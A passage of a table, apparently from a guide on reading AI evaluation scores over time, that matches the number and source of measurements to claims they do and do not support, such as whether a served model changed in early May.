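| Two, from one evaluator with the same harness | "The scores on March 3 and June 3 were within 5 points of each other." | "The score was stable from March to June." |
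| Many, from one evaluator with the same harness | "The quarterly averages were within 2 points of each other." | "There were no short faults." |
| Many, from several evaluators with a control model | "The served system changed in early May, and its score fell by about 5 points." | "The provider weakened the model to save money." |
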